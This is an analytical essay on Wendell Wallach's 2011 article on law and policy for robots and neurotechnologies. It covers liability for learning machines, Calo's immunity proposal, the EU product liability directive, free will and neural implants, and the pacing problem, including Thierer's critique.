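# Wendell Wallach's "From Robots to Techno Sapiens" on law and policy for robots and neurotechnologies

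## The article and its reason for treating robots and brain science together

"From Robots to Techno Sapiens", by the American ethicist Wendell Wallach, appeared in *Law, Innovation and Technology* in 2011 (volume 3, issue 2, from page 185). It discusses the ethics of robots and neurotechnologies, which lawyers usually handle separately, and how law and public policy should deal with them. Robots are machines that act with some independence from the people who run them. Neurotechnologies are drugs, devices and techniques that read or alter brain activity. Wallach treats them together because he sees both as part of one public argument about what it means to be human. This account is based on the article's abstract and its closing passage, which Wallach and Allen (2012) posted on their blog on 6 January 2012 under the title *Wallach Article on Law, Ethics and Robotics*. The Institute for Ethics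 and Emerging Technologies ran the same passage six days later as an excerpt, Wallach (2012), *From Robots to Techno Sapiens*.

### From moral machines to public policy

Wallach worked in the computer business before he turned to ethics. He founded and ran two consulting companies, whose clients included PepsiCo International and the State of Connecticut, and handed the companies over to partners and employees in 2001. He taught undergraduate seminars on robot ethics at Yale University in 2004 and 2005, and in 2005 he became chair of a study group on technology and ethics at Yale's Interdisciplinary Center for Bioethics. He and the philosopher Colin Allen then wrote *Moral Machines: Teaching Robots Right from Wrong* (2009), a book about how engineers might give a machine some ability to make moral decisions.

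Wallach explained why anyone should want a moral machine in a December 2008 talk on the book, which he later adapted for print (Wallach, 2010). He said that artificial systems had become so complex that their designers could no longer predict how they would respond to new inputs, and that the systems' decisions were already helping or harming people. He and Allen described two ways to build some ethics into a machine. In the top-down approach, a programmer takes an ethical theory (the Ten Commandments, utilitarianism, Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics) and tries to put it into a form that a computer can apply. In the bottom-up approach, the programmer starts with no explicit notion of the good and lets the machine acquire acceptable behaviour, roughly as a child does, or as evolution may have given people a moral sense. The last third of the book covers hybrids of the two. Wallach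 doubted that reasoning alone would be enough, and he asked whether a moral machine would also need emotions, consciousness, a body, or a grasp of what other people believe and intend.

Machine ethics is the study of how to build machines that take moral considerations into account in their own choices. Roboethics is the study of the ethical problems of building and using robots, such as safety, privacy and liability. EPFL, the Swiss technical university in Lausanne, separates the two in much the same way in its course material. In 2008, however, Wallach still listed "robo-ethics" among half a dozen names for a single field. An example that he and Allen took from Peter Norvig of Google illustrates the difference. Suppose that robots drive half the cars on American highways and yearly deaths fall from roughly 42,000 to 31,000. Machine ethics covers what a car should do when every manoeuvre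 endangers someone, while roboethics covers whether the makers can expect a reward or ten thousand lawsuits.

By 2011 roboethics had its own literature, much of it about particular uses of robots. *Robotics*, an issue of the journal *Philosophy & Technology* from that year, has papers on unmanned aircraft in war and on robots as carers. Some people in the field saw no place for moral machines. The delegates whose rules for robotics appear in *M5 Readings* held that robots are simply tools, and they addressed their rules to the people who design, sell and use robots.

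Wallach's move towards policy began in *Moral Machines*, whose last chapter has a section called "Embrace, Reject, or Regulate". He told an audience in 2008 that he often used the phrase for technology in general and enhancement technologies in particular, and that he had lately become especially interested in policy for the latter. In the same chapter, he and Allen predicted that legislatures would face demands to restrict or even ban research on sophisticated AI long before they considered rights for robots. Near the end of the 2011 article, Wallach applies the same three verbs in one sentence to robots and to "technologies that alter the mind/body", so the pairing was at least three years old by then. The article is for people who have to decide which values should inform public policy, whereas *Moral Machines* is largely for people who might build a robot with a conscience.

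### The public's unease, and four examples of it

Wallach begins the article with a point of method. Anyone who wants to deal with the ethical and legal problems of robotics has to look at them within the wider effect of emerging technologies on society. He then describes a public in two minds. New technologies fascinate people, who see in them a source of promise and productivity. Yet many also fear that they are surrendering the future to "a juggernaut of change" that will ruin values and institutions they cherish. As evidence of the fear he gives four examples:

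- the worldwide prohibition on human cloning
- restrictions on the sale of genetically modified food in the European Union
- the American controversy over research with embryonic stem cells
- international rules that forbid athletes to take growth hormone and performance-enhancing drugs

Wallach writes that innovation offers countless rewards but also brings dangers that are hard to predict, and he asks how humanity can gain the rewards while avoiding the dangers.

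The examples are weaker as a group than they appear, because people objected to them for different reasons. C. Christopher Hook, a hematologist and ethicist at the Mayo Clinic, explained part of the difference in *The Techno Sapiens Are Coming*, a January 2004 cover story in Christianity Today. He argued that cloning and embryonic stem-cell research trouble many people because they exploit other helpless human beings, while enhancement is much harder to oppose because it seems to affect only those who choose it. Objections to modified maize do not concern embryos either. *The Many Ethical Implications of Emerging Technologies*, an essay on the website Sustainable History, describes a stem-cell debate that drew in politicians and religious groups, and a separate debate about the ethics and safety of modified organisms. In sport, anti-doping rules protect fair competition and competitors' health,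 and they ban sprinters from taking a growth hormone that a doctor may lawfully prescribe to a child.

The regional differences Wallach describes are also evidence against a single general fear of technology, which should have produced more even opposition across regions. He places the food restrictions in Europe and the stem-cell dispute in the United States, where shoppers had by then been eating modified maize and soya for more than a decade.

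Respect for nature is a good candidate for a common root. Margaret Somerville, a professor of law and ethicist at McGill University in Montreal, made it a basic presumption of her ethics. In McGill Reporter's *Going on the ethical wallaby* (2006), she said that people may change nature, but whoever wants the change has to justify it. That would cover cloning, modified crops and probably doping, but stem-cell research fits this presumption badly. In *At what price, Immortality?*, a newspaper article of July 2011, Somerville recommended asking whether a technique repairs nature when it fails or does something impossible in nature, and she counted stem-cell therapies as repair. Yet in 2006, when Laidlaw profiled her for the *Toronto Star* in *Pulling the science handbrake*, stem-cell research was among her particular worries. Presumably she objected to the source of the cells, as Hook did.

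The examples raise two further problems for Wallach's argument. Governments or sports bodies intervened in three of them, and a political dispute hindered research in the fourth, so they fit poorly with the idea of technology as a juggernaut. ("Worldwide prohibition" is also too strong for cloning, since the United Nations' 2005 declaration against it binds no state.) And none of the four comes from robotics or brain science. I think they support a more modest claim, that people will restrict a technology when it affects something they value, and that makers of robots and brain devices should expect the same.

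Each of the four also concerns one product or practice, which a single set of rules can cover. In the closing passage that Wallach and Allen posted, Wallach worries more about the cumulative effect of many technologies at once, and he finds it unclear whether existing policy tools are adequate to deal with it.

### Where neuroscience and AI meet

Converging technologies are fields whose methods and effects increasingly combine. Wallach lists genomics, synthetic biology, nanotechnology, information technology and robotics, regenerative medicine, and neuroscience. The idea had been around in American science policy for a decade. In December 2001, a conference on "Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance" brought together nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science, and the National Science Foundation and other federal bodies published the proceedings.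 Hook complained in Christianity Today that the report acknowledged ethical concerns in places but never spelled them out. Among lawyers, Abel and Harmon (2010) called for more "joined-up" regulation of converging technologies.

Hook's article also gives a good example of convergence. Researchers in Georgia placed electrodes near the motor regions of the brain in patients with locked-in syndrome, who are fully aware but appear to be in a vegetative state. The patients learned to move a computer cursor by thought, which let them type. It is hard to say whether this device belongs to computing or neuroscience.

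Wallach pays particular attention to the overlap between neuroscience and AI, and describes how each field draws on the other. Neuroscientists use computer models to work out how structures in the nervous system process information, and they use simulations to test theories about mental activity. Engineers use findings about the brain to guide them in building particular cognitive abilities into machines. Artificial neural networks are a familiar example of this exchange. Their designers loosely copied the brain's arrangement of many simple connected units, and researchers now use such networks to decode signals from the brain.

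This exchange rests on the computational theory of mind, the view that mental activity is a form of information processing, which a machine could in principle reproduce. Wallach writes that the theory drives hypotheses about how likely it is that human intelligence can be reproduced artificially. In a passage from *Moral Machines* that Wallach read aloud in 2008, he and Allen traced the forecasts that computers would reach human level between about 2020 and 2050 to two assumptions, that the computational theory is correct and that Moore's law, the regular doubling of computer processing power, will continue to hold.

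The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2013) drew policy implications from the theory. He argued that the better scientists understand the functional structure of the human mind, the more of its properties people can in principle realise in something other than a biological body. Suffering is one of those properties, and he proposed a principle of avoiding its artificial creation. Wallach had already mentioned Metzinger's opposition to experiments that would give robots an architecture for feeling in the 2008 talk, where he predicted that such experiments would bring calls for review boards like those that oversee research on people and animals. Perhaps the best reason for treating the two fields together is that a discovery about pain in the brain could create a regulatory problem for a robotics laboratory.

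The theory has serious critics, whom Wallach also mentions in the abstract. John Searle made the best-known objection in 1980. He imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and following written rules for matching Chinese symbols with other Chinese symbols. The replies satisfy the Chinese speakers outside, but the person understands none of them. Searle held that a computer running a program is in the same position. Defenders answer that the whole system, person and rules together, understands Chinese. Other critics hold that thinking depends on having a body and acting in a physical world, so a description of the brain's information processing leaves out part of thinking.

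In *Cyborg Mind*, Calum MacKellar criticizes the comparison between brains and computers on biological grounds. A nervous system works through molecules and cells, a single neuron may connect directly with thousands of others, and activity slowly disappears unless something maintains it. These facts are reasons to doubt that anyone will copy the brain soon. They are weaker objections to the theory itself, because its defenders can accept that the brain's processing is enormously complicated without giving up the theory.

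Much of Wallach's case would hold even if Searle were right that simulating thought is not thinking. A simulation can test a theory of memory without remembering anything, and a brain implant changes its user whatever the nature of thought. Only the prospect of machines with minds like ours depends on Searle being wrong. A stronger objection to Wallach is that technologies that share a science may not need the same laws. A robot may injure a passer-by who never agreed to be near it, whereas a patient usually consents to an implant, and medical regulators already have procedures for drugs and devices. The scientific overlap is a reason for the people who write the two sets of rules to talk to each other, but a weaker reason to combine the rules.

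### The name "techno sapiens"

Techno sapiens are human beings whose minds or bodies technology has substantially changed. Wallach did not coin the term. Hook had used it in the cover story of Christianity Today's January 2004 issue, *Techno Sapiens*, and Somerville titled a chapter of her 2006 Massey Lectures, an annual Canadian series, "From Homo sapiens to Techno sapiens". According to *Genetic orphans* (2007), a review in the Montreal Review of Books, that chapter and a companion chapter dealt with the genetic manipulation of embryos, face transplants, combinations of humans with animals and with machines, clones, and euthanasia. Somerville used the phrase again in July 2011 to describe transhumanists' aim of using converging technologies to evolve beyond being human. Wallach's title has almost the same form as her chapter's, but that alone does not prove that he took it from there.

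Writers disagree about how much a human must change to become a techno sapiens. Somerville reports that transhumanists see only a difference of degree between reading glasses and the latest enhancements. In Christianity Today, Hook distinguished tools that people can switch off, such as calculators, from permanent implants or genetic changes that their children might inherit. Wallach's later article, *Techno sapiens, moral machines and the combinatorial impact of emerging technologies*, listed "the engineering of techno sapiens" separately from human enhancements and cyborg warriors, so by then he seems to have meant something more drastic than either.

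Wallach's title starts from the robot, where the title of Somerville's chapter starts from the natural human being, and this change reflects much of his argument. Engineers are giving machines abilities that used to be human, while doctors and others are putting technology into human bodies and brains, so the boundary between humans and machines is becoming hard to find. Wallach closes with questions about both developments. He asks which tasks people may properly turn over to robots, and when humans bring qualities to a task that no robot in the foreseeable future can emulate. He also asks when tinkering with the human mind or body is inappropriate, destructive or immoral. Answering either kind of question requires some idea of what is worth keeping in a human being.

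*A Tory And Liberal Spar On The Ethics Of A Posthuman Future* (2011) summarises Somerville's lectures as a case for a moral duty to preserve the human form itself. In her newspaper article, she called any intervention in a person's sense of self or consciousness "always unethical", which, taken literally, would rule out many psychiatric drugs. Wallach asks whether there is something essential and sacred about being human, but says such questions are not easy and leaves this one open. He is firmer that, in the meantime, policy should protect the responsibility and free will of individual human agents.

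## Two limits: human responsibility and freedom of will

Wallach makes two demands near the end of the article. The people who design, market and deploy a system should not escape responsibility for what it does, and society must reject technologies that "rob individuals of their freedom of will". Wallach puts both under the responsibility of the individual human agent in the closing passage. The connection makes sense, since it is hard to blame a person whose choices come from a brain implant. But the first demand decides who is responsible after something has gone wrong, while the second bans certain technologies outright.

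### Many hands and unpredictable machines

It is hard to assign responsibility for a machine that several firms built. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum explained why in a 1996 essay, which she later revisited with Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022). She described four barriers to accountability in a society that relies on computers for important tasks. The first is "many hands," the difficulty of assigning blame when many people contribute to an outcome. Second, developers can excuse a fault by saying that all software has bugs, which is partly true. Third, people blame the computer as if it were a moral agent. Fourth, companies own software without accepting liability for it.

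Machines that learn make this worse. Under product liability, a manufacturer is liable for harms it foresaw or should have foreseen. But Asaro (2016), in *The Liability Problem for Autonomous Artificial Agents*, pointed out that if a system keeps learning after it is sold, its behavior will depend on new data, which neither its designer nor its user controls. If unpredictability were the only problem, he thought, the law could manage it by holding liable whoever introduced it. However, such a machine also acts on its own without being a legal person. Someone who uses a hammer as a weapon is liable, but when a learning machine does damage, there may be no such person. Asaro compared this to the position of parents, who may be liable for a small child but usually not for an adult one, though the adult child, unlike the machine, can be a defendant.

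In a hypothetical case, a hospital buys a robot that lifts patients out of bed. One company built the robot, and a smaller firm supplied the software, which judges grip and balance and keeps adjusting itself to sensor data from the ward. The hospital has replaced the arm pads with cheaper ones and put off a software update. The robot then drops an eighty-year-old woman, who breaks her hip.

Her lawyer will probably start with the maker, which has the most money, and argue that the design was unsafe because a lifting robot should lower its load gently when its readings conflict. The maker replies that the supplier's software decided how hard to grip, and that the hospital changed the pads. The software firm replies that nobody can test a program in every situation, and that this one worked on delivery and learned its faulty behaviour on the ward. It may also point to a disclaimer in its contract.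 That defence is weak here, at least in the United States, where courts let software companies disclaim liability for lost data and money, but suits over physical injury go ahead, as the legal scholar Ryan Calo explained in *Open Robotics* (2011).

The claim against the hospital is ordinary negligence, because the hospital chose the pads and skipped the update. Legal experts cited in Communications of the ACM would hold an operator liable alongside the manufacturer if the operator failed to maintain the machine to the manufacturer's specifications. The hospital replies that nobody told it the update was related to lifting. All these answers are plausible, but the patient can't check any of them because the defendants hold the records.

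The case of the dropped patient is less puzzling than Asaro's general argument suggests. Nobody foresaw the exact chain of sensor readings, but anyone who sells a lifting robot can foresee that it may drop somebody. Courts commonly ask whether that kind of harm was foreseeable, not the precise way it came about. In *Regulatory challenges of robotics*, Leenes, Palmerini and colleagues (2017) judged that civil liability rules have coped quite satisfactorily with many new technologies, though they thought product liability might discourage fully autonomous vehicles. The harder problems in the patient's case are proof and how to divide the damages.

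The law has tools for both. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full sum from any liable party able to pay. Under strict liability, one designated party pays regardless of fault, as a tiger's keeper does if the animal escapes. Either rule could compensate the patient, but Asaro worried that wealthy manufacturers would stop customers from modifying their products, and that firms facing a large, uncertain risk would stay out of the market or soon go bankrupt.

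Wallach's principle excludes only the outcome in which everyone's excuse succeeds, so it does not settle which of these rules to adopt. He was more specific two years after the article, in *Engineering for Responsibility* (Wallach, 2013), the slides for a talk in Arizona. There he cited Nissenbaum's "many hands" and listed rules for computing artefacts. Under one rule, a person's responsibility does not shrink simply because more people become involved. The rules also limit responsibility to reasonably foreseeable effects, a restriction missing from the closing passage of the 2011 article. That restriction could matter a great deal for a learning machine.

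### Calo's limited immunity

Calo, then at Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society, feared that lawsuits would scare engineers and investors away from robotics. Gorlick (2009), in *As robots become more common, Stanford experts consider the legal challenges*, quoted him on the need to "immunize manufacturers from lawsuits in appropriate circumstances". Some people took his remarks in the press as a call for total immunity, so he clarified in a blog post, *Robotics & The Law*, that he wanted to bar certain claims, particularly those based on the range of things a robot can do. For example, he thought a family should not be able to sue the manufacturer if a teenager reprograms the household robot to menace his sister. He also suggested immunity for harm caused by a robot's safety features. He wrote that it may be fair to hold carmakers liable when an airbag needlessly injures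 someone, because cars are now well understood, but that personal robots might not survive the same treatment.

By 2011 Calo had narrowed the proposal to makers of "open" robots, which have no set function, run anyone's software and let owners change the hardware. Personal computers had flourished on that kind of openness. Their makers also had legal protection, because a crash usually causes only a loss of data or money, and American courts limit claims for such losses to the terms of the sales contract. A robot can break someone's leg, so its maker would not have that protection. The first users would probably include elderly and disabled people, with whom juries sympathise, and the defendants would have money. Calo expected companies to retreat to machines with a single function, such as robotic vacuum cleaners.

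He therefore asked Congress to consider barring suits against the maker of an open robot when the injury resulted from how the owner used it, from outside software the owner chose to run, or from the owner's changes to the hardware. If someone else's "yard work" program caused the robot to break a neighbour's fence, neither the owner nor the neighbour could sue the manufacturer. He modelled the proposal on two American statutes. One, from 1996, protects websites from liability for most of what their users post, and the other, from 2005, protects gun makers from most suits over what people do with guns.

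Under Calo's proposed immunity, the maker could still be sued if the robot was running the maker's own software on unmodified hardware, or if negligent design of the platform caused all of the damage. Calo rejected blanket immunity because it would remove an incentive to build safe robots. He did not think software companies needed the same protection, since they usually know what a program is for. He expected lawmakers to revisit the immunity if the industry flourished. Because victims might otherwise be able to sue only an owner with little money, he proposed that owners take out insurance, with far more cover for a robot that patrols a car park than for a toy.

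The hospital's robot would not qualify, because lifting patients is a set function. If the hospital had instead bought a general-purpose robot and installed the small firm's lifting program on it, the patient could sue the maker only if she could show that the problem clearly lay in the platform's design. She could still sue the software firm and the hospital.

Calo and Wallach would both hold a company responsible for its own bad design, and Wallach's closing passage does not require the maker to pay for everything. They disagree when damage has more than one cause. Suppose that the robot's arm is slightly too weak and the lifting program makes it lift slightly too much. Under Calo's rule the maker probably escapes liability, because its design did not cause all of the damage. Wallach's principle has no such exception, and it covers a company that sells a robot for others to program, because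 that company clearly designs and markets the robot.

It is hard to reconcile the two by reading Wallach's "responsibility" as purely moral, so that the maker owes the patient an apology and a better arm but no damages. His article is about law and public policy, and a statute that bars suits in advance is about the clearest way a legislature can excuse anyone. Wallach presumably knew of the proposal, because the blog he shared with his co-author carried Calo's abstract in November 2010. In that post, *Ryan Calo on the Legal Challenges Arising from Open Robotic Platforms*, Wallach and Allen (2010) called Calo's article "very interesting" without further comment.

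Calo's argument depends on a prediction that he could not yet test, because no court had decided a case about injury from a general-purpose robot. The argument is also more convincing for some victims than for others. An owner who is hurt after installing strange software took a risk. The neighbour with the broken fence and the woman with the broken hip did not, yet the immunity would apply to their claims too. In Stanford CIS's *Four Questions*, Calo later acknowledged that a robot whose behaviour nobody intended or foresaw might leave "a victim with no perpetrator", a problem that his immunity does not address.

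### The European rules in 2026

The European Union has taken nearly the opposite approach. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces the EU's 1985 product liability rules. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, so a robot that the hospital bought that summer stays under the old rules. Under the new rules, software is a product in its own right. The patient has to prove a defect, her injury and the link between them, but not that anyone was careless.

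The law also helps her prove her case. Once she has made her claim plausible, a court can order the defendants to disclose relevant evidence. The court must presume a defect if she shows that an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage. It must also presume a defect, or the causal link, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and she shows that the defect or link is likely. The defendants may rebut these presumptions.

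Most of the excuses in the example then fail. The maker is liable for defective software that it built into the robot, and if the robot was defective, the hospital's cheap pads do not reduce what the maker owes her. The software firm is also liable, and she can recover the full amount from either company. A disclaimer in a contract has no effect against her. A company can still use the bug excuse if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge at the relevant time could not have revealed the defect. Member states may keep existing laws that remove this defence, and may introduce new ones for particular categories of product. Where the defence remains, lawyers for the makers of learning machines will probably rely on it heavily.

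The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity, so European law protects hobby programmers from liability but not manufacturers. Calo would have protected manufacturers and was reluctant to extend that protection to programmers.

A hospital that merely uses the robot falls outside these rules, so national law governs the patient's claim against it. The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in September 2022, was meant to help with such claims by strengthening the procedural position of plaintiffs in non-contractual cases (Verfassungsblog, *Anatomy of a Fall*, 2025). The European Parliament's internal market committee considered it premature and unnecessary (European Parliament, *AI liability directive*). In February 2025 the Commission announced that it expected no agreement among the member states. It approved the withdrawal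 on 16 July, and the European Commission's *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025) made this official on 6 October. Wallach wanted to hold responsible those who design, market and deploy a system. Designers and marketers now face fairly firm European rules, but the liability of those who deploy it still depends largely on the country where the patient is injured.

### What it means to take away someone's will

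Wallach's closing passage doesn't define freedom of will, and philosophy gives legislators little help. Someone who accepts the computational theory of mind may doubt that any choice is free of prior causes, in which case there is no such freedom for an implant to remove. Lawyers work with more modest ideas. Courts set aside contracts signed under duress, and they do not usually convict a person for a movement during a seizure. By that standard, a device takes away people's freedom of will if it directly produces their actions or overpowers their judgement so thoroughly that their agreement means nothing. Making a choice more likely would not be enough.

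Suppose a court orders a violent offender to receive a brain implant that suppresses aggressive impulses as they arise. He has not agreed to it and cannot switch it off. Wallach's principle would clearly forbid this. A supporter of the order might answer that the man's rages had taken away his will and that the implant restores it, but he did not ask for this, and someone else controls the implant. Compulsion is a separate wrong from interfering with the will, however. A compulsory implant that only recorded his brain activity would violate his body and privacy but not his will, so lawmakers would need another principle to forbid it.

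Deep brain stimulation is an easier case, at least at first. Surgeons place electrodes in the brain to deliver a current that can relieve the tremor of Parkinson's disease. A patient who asks for the treatment gains control of her own hands, and Wallach's principle gives no reason to refuse her. But some patients have become impulsive after treatment, and such a patient may be delighted with a setting that alarms her family. *Neuroethics guidance documents* (O’Shaughnessy, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) reviewed fifteen sets of guidance and listed continuing consent to technologies that may alter the mind among the key concerns. Seeking continuing consent is sensible, and doctors can turn the current down and ask her again. But if she wants one thing with the current on and another with it off, neither this advice nor Wallach's principle settles which answer to believe.

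The hardest case is influence that nobody notices. A headband sold as a sleep aid could, for example, play brand names when the sleeper is most receptive. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, has adopted standards on neurotechnology that cover a similar case, companies that market to people during dreams, according to Health Tech World's *Unesco adopts global standards on neurotech ‘wild west’* (2025). The headband's wearer wakes with a preference without knowing where it came from. She can still choose not to buy the product, so on the lawyers' model she has kept her will. If Wallach meant to ban every influence that escapes notice, he would also have to ban background music in supermarkets. His principle does not settle the case, which is unfortunate because a company has more to gain from selling the headband than from forcing implants on anyone.

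"Manipulation" is a more useful word here than "robbing". UNESCO's experts wrote in a May 2025 draft, quoted by The Sociable, that neurotechnology "should never be used to exert undue influence or manipulation". A court could apply that standard by asking what the headband's seller did and concealed, without measuring how much will the wearer had left. The experts also object to certain uses of a technology, whereas Wallach, in his sentence, condemns technologies themselves. The distinction matters for electrodes, which may be used to help a patient or to control a prisoner.

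In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted the final Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, the first global standard in the field. It took effect on 12 November and contains rough counterparts to both of Wallach's principles. As UN News (2025) summarised the text, people should keep control over their minds and bodies, and developers, researchers and users should be accountable for what they do. The Recommendation also contains a warning about products that influence behaviour or foster dependency, and a call for clearer oversight of them, according to CADE's *UNESCO adopts first global ethical framework for neurotechnology*.

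The Recommendation is not binding on states, however, and each government decides whether to turn it into law. European product liability law will not fill the gap either. The new directive covers medically recognised damage to psychological health, so a patient could claim compensation if a defective implant made them ill. But the headband works as its maker intended, and its wearer is healthy and just likes one brand of coffee more than before, so she would probably have no claim.

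## Law and policy as control over the speed of development

Near the end of the 2011 article, Wallach gave ethics, law and public policy the "central role" of modulating how fast people develop and deploy robots and neurotechnologies. He did not think the law's main job would be to assign blame or ban technologies. A government can delay either development or deployment without delaying the other. Modulating the pace can also mean speeding it up, since Wallach thought that technological development, like an economy, could stagnate as well as overheat.

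### How restraint could protect innovation

Wallach gives his reasoning in a few sentences of the closing passage and leaves the last step to the reader. Hurrying a technology into use while compromising on safety, appropriate use and responsibility invites a disaster in which the technology plays a part. The disaster does its own harm, and the public sometimes reacts with restrictions that bear little relation to the danger and hold up useful work along with the dangerous kind. Anyone who wants the benefits of robots and brain devices therefore has a selfish reason to accept some restraint early, so the argument should appeal to investors as much as to worried patients.

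The passage contains no examples, but Wallach's 2015 talk *A Dangerous Master*, given on the day the book of that name came out, lists several disasters, including Bhopal, Chernobyl and thalidomide. Thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects around 1960, supports only part of the argument. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, kept asking for better evidence, so the drug never went on general sale in the United States and far fewer children were harmed there than in Europe. Slowing deployment worked, but it did not prevent a reaction to the disaster abroad. In 1962 Congress passed a law that made companies prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. That reaction is also hard to call irrational, although economists have long argued about how many useful medicines the law delayed.

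The link between haste and negligence is also weak. A company can spend ten years on a brain implant and still hide its test results, and another can work both quickly and carefully. If the problem is neglected safety, lawmakers could require safety directly and ignore speed. Wallach's best reply would probably be that nobody knows at first which safety rules a new technology needs, and finding out takes time.

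### The comparison with economic policy

When an economy overheats, people want to buy more than firms can supply, and prices rise. When a central bank sees inflation rising, it raises interest rates, which makes borrowing more expensive and reduces spending. It has a legal mandate to do this, usually to keep prices stable. Wallach does not mention central banks in the passage, but his comparison raises the question of who would slow the development of technology, and with what tools.

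By analogy, a technology overheats when developers release devices faster than anyone can test them or learn to use them safely. Nobody publishes a monthly figure for this. Patents and research budgets measure activity, which may be healthy, and injury reports arrive late. Some current AI rules impose extra duties when a model's training compute, the amount of calculation used to make it, exceeds a threshold. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warned that developers can now improve a model's abilities by using more computing power when it answers, which may make such thresholds less effective.

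Law and policy also lack a tool as broad as an interest rate, which affects almost every borrower at once. Medical approvals, liability rules, research grants and export licences each affect a particular product or field. In 2015, Wallach gave the example of the US Supreme Court's 2013 decision that human genes could not be patented, made when people believed that patents covered 44 per cent of them. He said that this one action altered the course of genomics. That may be true, but a court cannot regularly adjust the strength of such a decision as a central bank adjusts interest rates.

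Most people support a central bank's mandate to keep prices stable, but they do not agree on how fast brain implants should be developed. A paralysed patient waiting for an implant and a worker whose employer might one day demand one would choose very different speeds. Economists have begun to model the question. *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, a 2024 article by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, recommends gradual adoption while society learns about the risks. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on pacing AI, cites it. Any such model needs an estimate of how bad the harms could be, and the patient and the worker would probably disagree about that too.

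The comparison is a useful reminder that policy can be too strict or too lax, but it does not explain how to design an institution. Wallach doubted that existing mechanisms could manage the combined effects of converging technologies. For example, a medical regulator can hold back an implant that lets a paralysed person steer a robotic arm, but it has little control over the decoding software or the arm's motors, which other industries may be improving. A sudden advance in either could change what the implant can do while the regulator is still studying the old version.

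### The pacing problem

In 2011 Wallach left open whether progress was accelerating. If discovery continued at its "relatively robust pace", he wrote, there might be plenty of chances to consider new ways of directing particular lines of research, but foresight and planning would become much more pressing if technological development was truly accelerating. This is a reasonable way to handle uncertainty, but policymakers would need a good indicator to tell which is true, and if development is accelerating, they will have lost time by waiting to find out. It seems safer to start planning before they know.

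By 2015 Wallach was more definite. In the talk he called himself a "friendly skeptic" and doubted that anyone knew enough about intelligence to build a machine equal to a human being, but he said that development was accelerating, whether exponentially or not, and that oversight was falling further behind. He ended with almost the same conditional statement as in 2011. The book calls this lag in oversight the pacing problem, which Wallach defined as the gap between the introduction of a technology and the establishment of laws, regulations and oversight to shape its safe development. He added that there had always been such a gap. In a later article in *Proceedings of the IEEE*, Wallach and Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, argued that under traditional regulation the gap is likely to lead to either no rules or bad ones, because rules written in a hurry soon go out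 of date.

The pacing problem is not by itself a reason to slow technology down, because lawmakers could instead try to work faster or rely on law that does not need frequent changes. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), which cites Wallach's book, favors the second approach. Congress drafted the 1976 Copyright Act to be neutral between technologies, yet home video recorders and later streaming led to disputes that Congress had not foreseen. The article concludes that the common law and similarly broad statutes often cope better with change than detailed statutes. Negligence law, for example, can already deal with a hospital that skips an update to its lifting robot. But the patient can sue only after the robot has dropped her, and Wallach wanted policymakers to act earlier.

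Many specialists expect the gap to persist. In *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a survey of experts on European AI policy, 81 per cent of respondents thought it likely or very likely that within ten years AI would outstrip governments' capacity to regulate it. Forty-six per cent thought governments were unlikely to significantly restrict larger and more capable models for safety reasons in the next few years, and 41 per cent were neutral.

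### Thierer's case against slowing down

Permissionless innovation is the policy of allowing new technologies by default and dealing with harms as they appear. Adam Thierer, then at the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, wrote a book defending it. In April 2016, before a public discussion with Wallach, he reviewed Wallach's book in *Wendell Wallach on the Challenge of Engineering Better Technology Ethics*. Thierer (2016) called the book by far the most thoughtful of the recent books critical of technology that he had read. He summed up its advice as "Slow down!" and disagreed with much of it.

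Thierer mainly objected that people often cannot tell in advance which innovations to slow, and that they find out through trial and error. Delay also harms people by postponing things that would have improved their lives. He saw little evidence for Wallach's statement that the accelerating pace undermines everyone's quality of life, and he doubted that society could agree on what counts as harm or on the "shared values" meant to guide the slowing. He also complained that Wallach gave no test for when precaution makes sense. Under Thierer's own rough test, precaution is justified only for harm that is highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic.

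Most robots would pass that test easily, because a maker can recall a dangerous machine, such as one that drops patients. Thierer wrote that the case for prudence is easier to make for medicine and biotechnology that might alter human nature, and he asked how much of a person's body bionic parts could replace before that person ceased to be human. He was therefore closer to Wallach on techno sapiens than on robots.

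Thierer remarked in an aside that a rigid belief in the pacing problem comes close to technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and that society can do little except adapt. He thought such a belief treats technical change as almost a force of nature. But in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism*, Thierer (2018) called himself a "soft" determinist, someone who thinks that technology drives social change but also responds to social pressure. Wallach seems to have believed much the same, so the charge does little to weaken his position.

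Wallach had already answered some of this in the book and the 2015 talk. He answered the idea that nobody can steer technology by pointing to inflection points, when a small intervention can greatly change where a technology ends up. He used them to reject the dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980, that people cannot foresee a technology's effects while it is young and cannot easily control it once it is entrenched. His talk also contains a reply to trial and error, which can be a very expensive way to learn. In the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, three components failed at once, and the engineers had prepared for each failure separately but had never considered the combination.

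He conceded in the book that precaution can slow beneficial research and put a country with strict rules at a competitive disadvantage. Thierer seems to be right about the missing test.

The political scientist Dotson (2015), in *Technological Determinism and Permissionless Innovation as Technocratic Governing Mentalities*, treated both determinism and permissionless innovation as ways of thinking that obstruct democratic control over technology. This view has some merit, because if new technologies are permitted by default, the public mostly adapts to whatever arrives, which is roughly what a determinist expects.

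After their discussion, Thierer (2017) reported in *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything* that he and Wallach began from different philosophies but largely agreed in practice. Both accepted, a little grudgingly, that soft law would have to fill much of the gap. Soft law means standards, codes of conduct and similar norms that no state enforces directly.

Some of Thierer's objections to the book also apply to the 2011 article. A legislature cannot adjust the speed of development without some idea of the right speed, so his objections about knowledge, shared values and the lack of a test are as serious for the article as for the book. His complaint about the quality of life concerns a sentence in the book. The charge of determinism fits the article poorly, because Wallach treated acceleration there as an open question and used "juggernaut" to describe what other people feared.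 The objection about the harm of delay is also weaker against the article, because he presented restraint there as a way to keep innovation going.

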